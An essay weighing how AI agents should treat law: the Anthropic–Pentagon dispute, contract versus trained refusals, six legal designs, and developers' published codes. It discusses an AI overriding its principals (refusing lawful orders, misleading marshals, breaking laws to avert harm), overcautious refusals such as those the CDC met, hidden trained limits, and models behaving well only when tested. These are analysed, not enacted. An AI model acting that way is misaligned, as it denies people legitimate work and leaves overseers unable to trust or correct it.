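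On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling may not be final either, since Fortune reported that the government was expected to fight it.

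Neither court has decided whether Anthropic was right to refuse. In Waldron's terms, a company can have a right to refuse and still be wrong to do so. Lin would have had the same reasons to rule for Anthropic if it had banned the military from using Claude to plan disaster relief and Hegseth had responded in the same way. Lin also did not decide whether the surveillance Amodei feared would be legal.

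### Who should decide military policy?

In a democracy, soldiers take orders from officials whom voters can remove. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument whether or not one trusts Hegseth.

Suppose 30 companies supply software for one military operation and each attaches two moral conditions. The commander would have to satisfy 60 private rules, written by people who don't answer to voters and can't see the intelligence. Some of those rules might be better than the law. But if Anthropic is allowed to rule out autonomous weapons, another company can rule out helping to defend Taiwan, and people who admire the first restriction might be horrified by the second.

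The government also says that a tool that may refuse is unreliable. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. A commander with four minutes before a missile lands would not have time to make that call.

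The Department has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military very little. The Department could still object on principle, because accepting one supplier's conditions encourages others to add their own. But intentions change, and if the Department is sincere about its own, it is hard to see why it resisted so strongly putting them in a contract.

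### Why might a supplier say no?

Suppliers often turn down work, and an engineer can decline to design a weapon without taking control of the military. Amodei acknowledged that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The two restrictions were already in place when the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

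This defense depends on the customer being able to use another supplier. If only one company could make a model good enough to defend a country against cyberattacks, its refusal really would be a kind of veto.

Anthropic also argues that the law does little to restrict these two uses. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive the Department wrote for itself. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Department can revise it without asking Congress. In surveillance, an agency can lawfully buy data that AI agents can then turn into a file on everyone in a city.

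A promise to allow "all lawful uses" also depends on whose lawyers decide what is lawful. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a court that met in secret. The public learned of this in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it. A supplier that had promised in 2006 to support all lawful uses would have found it very hard to object before that ruling, even though the collection had been illegal all along on the appeals court's reading.

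The argument from thin law supports a temporary limit where the law lags behind technology, much as Marchant recommends soft law until legislators act. If Congress then debates the use and approves it with proper safeguards, a company that still refuses would need to argue that the use is wrong, not just that the law is out of date.

### Contracts, training and refusals in the moment

Much of the dispute was confused because people used "refuse" to mean several different things. A company can write a limit into a contract or train the model not to do something. A model can also judge for itself, during a task, that it shouldn't continue.

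| Where the limit is | Who chooses it, and when | Can the customer know about it beforehand? | Can it stop a task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Company and customer, before signing | Yes | No |
| Training | Company, before release | Partly, through disclosure and testing | Yes |
| The model's own judgment | The model, during the task | Very little | Yes |

Anthropic's two restrictions were in the contract. Lin found that the company couldn't enforce them technically, couldn't see the military's prompts, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the military had it. The complaint about unreliable tools therefore has almost no force against these restrictions. If the Department had broken the contract during an attack, Claude would have kept working unless its training led it to refuse, and lawyers could have handled the dispute later. The argument about elected officials has some force,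 but those officials can read the terms and decline to sign.

A contract protects the public only weakly, though, for the same reasons. If an agency used Claude on a classified network to watch Americans, Anthropic might never find out, so a company that thinks such a use would be terrible has a reason to want more than a contractual promise.

Training a limit into the model gives more protection, but it also makes mistakes more likely to have consequences. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Safeguards meant for the general public had apparently interfered with the agency's legitimate work. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

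A customer can find many trained refusals by testing, and the Department tests each model before using it. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 of the military's requests. The chance that a random sample of test requests contains no wrong refusal is:

1,000 requests: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 37%

5,000 requests: 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = about 0.7%

So a few thousand tests would almost certainly reveal the problem. They probably wouldn't reveal a limit that a company had hidden and that took effect only in rare circumstances. By the summer, a hidden limit of this kind had become the government's main fear. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral views. Lin found no evidence that the company had done so or planned to. The judges in Washington were more worried. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can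 Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box".

Much therefore depends on whether the company discloses the limits it trains into a model. A disclosed limit works like a contract term that enforces itself, and the customer can still go elsewhere. Hiding the limit takes that choice away from officials and comes close to the sabotage that Congress had in mind. Even an honest company can't fully remove the fear of hidden limits, because nobody can yet inspect a model thoroughly enough to prove it has none. But this is true of every supplier, including one that has agreed to all lawful uses.

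Both of the government's arguments are strongest when a model refuses a lawful order on its own judgment. No official has accepted the refusal, and possibly nobody at the company expected it. A supplier's freedom to decline work is also a poor defense, because the supplier has already taken the job and shouldn't leave it half done.

Comparing the model to a soldier does little to justify letting it refuse lawful orders. American soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders but obey lawful ones. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that exempted people from military service only if they objected to all wars, not just the one they were being sent to fight. The army is unlikely to accept software that refuses to take part in particular wars when its soldiers can't.

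Still, the model's own judgment may be the only protection against a lawful atrocity that nobody foresaw, because the contract can't stop the task and the developer trained the model only against the abuses it had thought of. As with refusals to obey unjust laws, many of the model's refusals would be mistakes, and some would do far more harm than others. Declining to start sorting citizens by religion causes a delay while an official looks for another way to do it, whereas stopping halfway through intercepting a missile may kill people.

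A developer could therefore let a model refuse lawful orders only in extreme cases, and have it decline before starting a task whenever possible. It could also tell customers in advance what kinds of orders the model might decline, with examples. These wouldn't cover every case, but a general who knew that a model might refuse to draw up lists of people by religion could decide not to buy it, or could question the purpose of such a list.

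## Should the law be a floor, a ceiling or one input among many?

A developer who lets a model refuse lawful orders in extreme cases has already mixed two standards, the law and something like a conscience. There are other ways to mix them. Developers have at least six designs to choose from:

- Obey every law.
- Obey a core of laws, such as those against murder, theft and fraud.
- Obey the law, but refuse to take part in grave wrongs, even if the law commands or allows them.
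- Obey the law unless it violates human rights.
- Treat the law as a weighty reason that stronger moral reasons can defeat.
- Do anything the principal wants if the law permits it, and never refuse on moral grounds.

Four of the six designs make the law a floor, with or without exceptions. The "weighty reason" design treats the law as one input among many. The last design, as in the Defense Department's phrase "all lawful uses", makes the law both a floor and a ceiling.

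### Six designs and five cases

Five cases from earlier sections show how the designs differ:

- While paying for a woman's cabin, an agent learns that the heater in the cabin next door, where strangers are staying, leaks carbon monoxide. Nobody has a legal duty to warn them.
- A driverless car is on a highway with a limit of 65 miles per hour, and everyone else is doing 75.
- In 1851, US marshals tell an agent to search passenger lists for a man who has escaped from slavery.
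- A government lowers the retirement age for judges so that it can replace them with loyal ones, and tells an agent to send the dismissal letters. Suppose that no higher law forbids this.
- An agency lawfully buys location data and tells an agent to compile a file on everyone in a city.

We assume that each agent is loyal to its principal, follows the rules that would bind a human in its place, and has no standards beyond those in its design.

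| Design | Heater next door | Traffic at 75 | Marshals' order | Judges' dismissal | Files on a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every law | Says nothing | Drives at 65 | Searches | Sends letters | Compiles them |
| Core laws | Says nothing | Probably drives at 75 | Searches | Sends letters | Compiles them |
| Conscientious refusal | Says nothing | Drives at 65 | Refuses | Probably sends letters | Probably refuses |
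| Human rights override | Says nothing | Drives at 65 | Refuses | Might refuse | Probably refuses |
| Weighty reason | Warns the family | Probably drives at 75 | Refuses, and might mislead the marshals | Depends on its view of the government | Depends on its view of privacy |
| Whatever is lawful | Says nothing | Drives at 65 | Searches | Sends letters | Compiles them |

The agent that obeys only core laws still searches for the fugitive, even though a sensible list of core laws would leave out the Fugitive Slave Act. Leaving out a law frees the agent to break it, but doesn't give the agent a reason to refuse an order from its principal, who here is a marshal.

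Obeying every law and doing whatever is lawful give the same results in all five cases, but they differ in what a developer may add. A developer who treats the law as a floor can also train the agent to warn people whose lives are in danger and to refuse to compile files on a whole city, because the law forbids neither. If the law is a ceiling, the agent would have to compile the files. It could warn the family unless the woman told it to keep quiet.

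Adding moral requirements on top of the law doesn't help when the law itself requires someone to do wrong. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 fined marshals $1,000 for refusing to carry out a warrant, so an agent held to a marshal's duties couldn't refuse without breaking the law. Allowing it to refuse would require an exception to the legal floor.

Conscientious refusal works well against the worst order but probably fails in the case of the judges, because dismissal letters look like ordinary personnel work. It also fails in the heater case, where the agent is given nothing to refuse. Treating the law as a weighty reason is the only design that produces a warning, and it would do best in every column if the agent's judgment were perfect. With imperfect judgment it could do worst, because unjust commands are rare and even an accurate agent would wrongly flag many good ones.

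### Is a floor just a very heavy weight?

O'Keefe first proposed law-following AI in a series of online posts in 2022. He thought an agent that tried to minimize its chance of ever breaking the law would be too cautious to be useful, so a developer might instead have it weigh legal risk heavily and keep that risk at an acceptable level. One reader objected that this was still a cost-benefit calculation, and wanted something more like a chess program, which never considers illegal moves rather than giving them a low score. For example, a robot could rule out any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone.

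That rule is stricter than it sounds. American roads see about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel, so the chance that a 100-mile drive kills someone is roughly:

100 × 1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1.2 in a million

A chess program can determine with certainty which moves are illegal, but an agent often has to estimate whether an action would break the law. Even a strict legal floor therefore needs a threshold for how likely a breach must be before the agent stops. If the agent stopped whenever a breach was possible, it couldn't book a taxi for a trip.

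Treating the law as a floor still differs from treating it as a weighty reason. If an agent knows that an act is illegal, a large enough benefit can justify the act when the law is only a weighty reason, but not when it is a floor. The difference matters most when someone is lying to the agent about the benefit.

Treating the law as one input can also mean learning from laws that don't apply. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that earlier writers mostly saw law as a way to police AI and neglected its use in teaching AI how to act. Suppose a user asks an AI for the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on what turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500, and the room costs $1,000. No statute settles whether the AI should book it or find a cheaper one in Indianapolis. But courts have spent centuries working out how an agent should read a vague instruction,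 and they would not let the AI pick the room that earns its developer a higher commission.

An American agent could learn from European data protection law that combining purchased data can harm people even if each purchase is legal. But the agent would need a reason to learn from Europe rather than from a country with weaker rules, and American law doesn't supply one.

### What does the law add to good values?

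Another reader of O'Keefe's posts asked why an AI with good values would need the law, since it would do what clearly good laws require anyway, and following bad laws would make it worse.

O'Keefe replied that this doesn't work for an intent-aligned AI, which has no reason of its own to respect a law that its principal wants to break. Giving an AI a complete set of good values seemed harder than getting it to do what its principal wants. O'Keefe also pointed to the law's agreed sources and its ways of settling disputes, and guessed that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among ones that ignored it.

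This is a good answer about intent-aligned AI, but the reader was asking about an AI with good values, and some developers now train their models on long statements of values. Even those models have reasons to care about the law. Imagine two sisters whose father has died without a will, each represented by a well-meaning agent. One agent thinks the house should go to the sister who nursed him, and the other thinks it should go to the sister who is poor. Both views are decent, and the agents might never agree. The law gives each sister half, and a good agent would see the point of accepting that. But it could do so by treating the law as a strong reason, without treating it as a moral floor.

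The law can also be a backup in case an AI's values fail. *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers* raises the concern that words like "fairness" and "wellbeing" in Anthropic's statement of values for its Claude models are too vague to restrain a model that has gone wrong. If Claude wanted to do something bad, it could choose a strange idea of fairness that allowed it, but it would have a harder time finding a definition of forgery that allowed forging a doctor's note.

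Suppose training in good values fails to stop 5% of an agent's frauds, and training in the law also fails to stop 5%. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If one flaw causes both failures, the share stays close to 5%. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) gives reasons to expect shared flaws. She argues that the hard part is getting an agent to internalize any constraint, whether from law or ethics. In experiments, some models have recognized a test, behaved well during it and behaved differently afterwards. She calls the legal version of this "performative compliance". This problem counts against all six designs, so it doesn't help in choosing between them, but it does mean that nobody should expect two kinds of training to give twice the protection.

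The same reader raised a stranger case, in which a patient asks for a cure and the best treatment is illegal on a technicality. An agent that never mentions the treatment fails the patient, but an agent that begins every plan by persuading people to change the law may also be undesirable. A developer can solve the first problem fairly easily, because telling someone that a treatment exists is usually legal. It is less obvious how much lobbying an agent should do to make its own work easier.

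### Human rights as an override

Kolt and colleagues suggest a way to deal with unjust laws without relying entirely on an AI's conscience. Developers could align AI with the human rights in international law, even where a country's own law may violate them. This keeps some of the advantages of law, because governments wrote these rights down and agreed to them. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without a vote against. More than 170 countries have since joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty.

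Human rights are hard to use as a floor because most of them have exceptions. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government interfere with privacy if the law provides for it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as public safety. An AI agent asked to compile files on a whole city would therefore have to judge whether the files were necessary, which people already disagree about.

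Even experts on human rights reach opposite conclusions about the same law. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's 2010 ban on covering one's face in public, but in 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that France had violated the rights of two women by fining them under the ban. An agent that processed French fines and put human rights above French law would have to choose between the court and the committee.

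A developer could avoid many of these disputes by using only the rights that the Covenant doesn't let governments suspend even in an emergency. These include freedom from torture and slavery, and the right to recognition as a person before the law. This short list would have stopped an agent from carrying out the marshals' order or following the German judges who treated Jews as legally dead. But it omits privacy and the independence of judges, so the agent would still compile the files and send the dismissal letters.

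Countries have also accepted these treaties on different terms. The United States joined the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles would not, by themselves, create rules for American courts to enforce. China signed in 1998 and has never ratified. A company that put the Covenant above national law in those countries would give it a force that their governments had withheld. Hardly anyone would mind if a company used the Covenant to override a law allowing slavery, but many people would mind if it overrode the French ban on face coverings.

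The override also has to specify what an agent may do once a law fails the test. The agent could refuse to search for the fugitive, or it could treat the law as void and help to hide him. The phrase "unless it violates human rights" allows either, so a developer who wants the agent only to refuse must add that limit.

### Does the spirit of the law bring back the AI's values?

Every design that relies on law must settle whether an agent follows the letter of the law or its spirit. Hernandez Delgado thinks that either choice causes trouble for people who prefer law to values. An agent that follows the letter may find the "nearest unblocked strategy", a way to get the forbidden result that the wording doesn't cover. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which Hernandez Delgado argues "collapses back into value alignment".

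Suppose a town bans petrol vehicles from its park, and a company asks its AI agent to book the park for electric kart racing. The ban's wording allows this, but the council's minutes show that residents had complained about noise and near misses with children, so an agent that cares about the spirit of the ban declines. It doesn't need an opinion about noise to do this, since a clerk who loved motor racing could read the same minutes and reach the same conclusion. An agent can understand a law's purpose without sharing it, so the argument that it needs its own moral views to follow the spirit of the law fails in this case.

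The argument that the spirit of the law reduces to the AI's own values is stronger when the law's purpose is disputed. Perhaps one councillor voted for the ban to keep the park quiet, another to keep the air clean, and a third to please a brother who rents out bicycles. Electric karts are fine if the purpose was clean air, but the minutes don't settle what it was, so an agent's choice will probably reflect the values its developer gave it. The argument therefore holds in hard cases but not in every case, and nobody has measured how common the hard cases are.

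Kolt and colleagues share the worry about wording. They describe "legal zero-days", unnoticed flaws in the law that a capable AI might find and exploit, but acknowledge that lawyers routinely exploit loopholes for their clients. They suggest several remedies, including rules borrowed from the legal profession, such as the ban on frivolous claims. An agent could then help its user exploit a genuine gap in the tax code without having to serve each tax's purpose, as long as it didn't rely on absurd readings. This requires less moral judgment than following the spirit of every law, though somebody still has to decide which readings are absurd.

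### When an AI chooses which laws count

In the same survey, Kolt and colleagues warn that letting an AI decide which laws deserve obedience could make the law more ambiguous, "undermine the universal and equal application of law" and eventually erode the rule of law.

Two landlords in a city that caps rents might use different AI agents. One agent treats the cap as binding. The other comes from a developer who thinks rent caps harm tenants in the long run, so it treats the cap as only a weak reason to limit the rent and helps its landlord charge more. Tenants on the same street would then get different protection from the same law, depending on which software their landlord bought. If this became common, people would have less reason to put up with laws they disliked, since their neighbors' agents would be ignoring laws the neighbors disliked.

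Kolt and colleagues point out that human officials also choose which laws to apply. Prosecutors drop cases, and judges strike down statutes. But a developer that ranks laws privately lacks the safeguards that apply to these officials. A prosecutor usually answers to voters or to a minister, and a judge has to publish reasons that a higher court can reject.

The warning has much less force against an agent that only refuses. If an agent declines to file an eviction because it considers the law gravely unjust, the landlord can still file it, and the tenant's legal position hasn't changed. By contrast, when an agent helps a landlord break the rent cap, the tenant loses money that the law protected. The danger to the rule of law comes mainly from the designs that let an agent break laws: the weighty reason, the human rights override in its stronger form, and the core of laws, which lets an agent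 break any law left off the list.

### What the developers have written

Three large developers have published documents about how their models should behave, and none fits neatly into one row of the table.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to treating the law as a weighty reason. It lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh, and following relevant laws among good professional habits. Anthropic also wants Claude's conscience to be a backstop if the law allows something terrible or changes for the worse, and wants Claude to support checks and balances whether or not the law requires them.

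Under this constitution, Claude should refuse the marshals and would probably refuse to compile the city's files. It might refuse to send the judges' letters, after considering whether the government had gained its power fairly and whether anyone could still hold it to account. But Claude has fewer ways to object than the weighty reason would allow. It may decline openly, as a conscientious objector, but it may not lie to the people it works for or sabotage their work, for example by sending the marshals to the wrong house.

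OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a floor. As Kolt and colleagues note, it requires models to comply with applicable laws, and neither developers nor users can override that rule. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI conceded that the rule would be controversial in countries whose legal systems permit or require human rights violations. In September 2025, it added a statement that nobody should use its models for harms such as genocide, forced labor, persecution or mass surveillance. Together, these passages resemble the human rights override, but only for refusals. A model that followed them would turn down the marshals and the city files, but would probably send the judges' letters. OpenAI has since agreed to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, with some limits, so a contract may conflict with the published document.

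Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on September 14, 2026. The code applies to the company's own MAI models, not to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and aims to keep humans in control. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a chain of command in which the code comes first, then the policies of the business that deploys the model, then the user's preferences. A model should fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code, and it must never resist shutdown or hide its actions from human auditors.

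The law isn't one of the three levels. Hennis quotes no rule that ranks statutes against the code, only a statement that the chain of command doesn't change anyone's existing legal obligations. The law therefore still binds Microsoft and its customers, while the code guides the model. If an MAI model found the marshals' order contrary to the code, it would openly stop work and let them switch it off. Microsoft doesn't yet train its models on the draft. A revised version, due around the end of the year, will guide development from 2027.

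| Document | Role of the law | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | One of many values to weigh | Weighty reason, with objections limited to open refusal |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A rule that users and developers can't override | Human rights override, limited to refusals |
| Microsoft's draft code | Binds the people and companies, outside the model's chain of command | Conscientious refusal, with Microsoft's code as the conscience |

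All three companies wrote these documents themselves, which revives the complaint that nobody elected them. In the United States, a legislature could not easily choose the design instead. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems. They also describe how the federal government has tried to influence models' values anyway, through executive orders, purchasing rules and enforcement actions.

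### Why refusing is easier to justify than lawbreaking

With good reason, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all give their models more freedom to decline a task than to break a law or resist the people in charge.

Prohibitions don't conflict with each other, because an agent can obey all of them at once by doing nothing, whereas duties to act can conflict, as when two patients need the same ambulance. A developer can therefore add any number of refusals to a legal floor without forcing the agent to break the law, except in the unusual case where the law requires the agent to act. Anthropic's constitution uses the same logic for its few absolute limits. Claude can always respect all of them by refusing, although the document acknowledges that refusing can have serious downsides.

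A mistaken refusal is also easier to put right than a mistaken decision to break the law. If an agent declines to book a hall for a political meeting because it wrongly thinks the meeting is dangerous, the organizer can phone the hall. But if it breaks into a company's computers to prove a mistaken belief that the company is poisoning a river, customers' private records may end up on the internet. Those customers never chose to deal with the agent, and the law it broke was there to protect them.

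Doing more than the law requires is usually easy to justify as well, because legislators have normally left people free to do it. A shop may accept returns after the legal deadline, and an agent that runs the shop may do the same if the owner agrees. Without that agreement, the agent could be giving away someone else's money, as it would if it tipped every courier generously from its user's bank account. A warning about a leaking heater is an easy case because it costs the user nothing.

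Some philosophers doubt there is any deep moral difference between acting and failing to act. In a 1975 article, James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and slides under the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith.

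If Rachels is right, an agent can't excuse every refusal by saying that it did nothing. But the two men in his example have the same motive and know exactly what will happen. A developer is choosing a rule for millions of uncertain situations, and the agent will misunderstand something in many of them. The developer can agree with Rachels about Jones and still prefer agents whose mistakes mostly consist of unfinished work.

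### When refusing does the harm

The preference for refusing works badly when someone urgently needs the agent to act. In October 2012, Savita Halappanavar went to a hospital in Galway, Ireland, while miscarrying at 17 weeks. She asked the doctors to end the pregnancy, but they declined because the fetus still had a heartbeat. Irish law allowed abortion only if there was a real and substantial risk to the woman's life. She developed sepsis and died a week after she arrived. An official inquiry found that staff had failed to monitor the infection properly and that worry about the law had affected their decisions.

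An agent that declined whenever an act might be illegal would repeat that mistake quickly and consistently. In this case the law allowed treatment once the danger was great enough, so the agent could have avoided the mistake without permission to break the law. It would have had to treat waiting as a dangerous choice too, and get a senior doctor and a lawyer on the phone within minutes. A developer could require this whenever a person's life may depend on the answer.

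Refusing can also hurt the user the agent was trying to protect from injustice. Kolt and colleagues ask what an AI should do about a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. If the agent refuses to prepare a return under that law, its user still owes the tax and may also owe a fine for filing late. The agent would do more good by filing the return and explaining how to challenge the tax. Conscientious refusal makes much more sense for an agent that works for the tax office than for one that works for the taxpayer.

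Stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. An agent that manages a patient's insulin pump can't withdraw because it discovers that the hospital overcharges the poor. It has to keep the patient safe until a nurse takes over, though it can object to the billing in the meantime. The common law has a similar rule for people who begin a rescue.

In some cases, every lawful option is terrible. In the summer of 1940, Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania, faced crowds of Jewish refugees who needed transit visas to escape through Japan. His ministry had told him to issue them only to people who had enough money and permission to enter another country. Most of the refugees didn't qualify. Sugihara asked for an exception, the ministry refused, and he issued more than 2,000 visas anyway.

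An agent limited to conscientious refusal would have turned those refugees away, because saving their lives required issuing visas that the rule prohibited. An agent that treated rules as strong but not decisive reasons might have saved them. But the same freedom would let an agent issue visas to anyone who told it a sufficiently frightening story, and a developer can't give that freedom to one consulate's agent without giving it to every copy.

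A developer who rejects that freedom should still make sure people can act without the agent. Sugihara wrote his visas by hand, and they would have been useless if border guards' computers had accepted only visas that an agent had approved.
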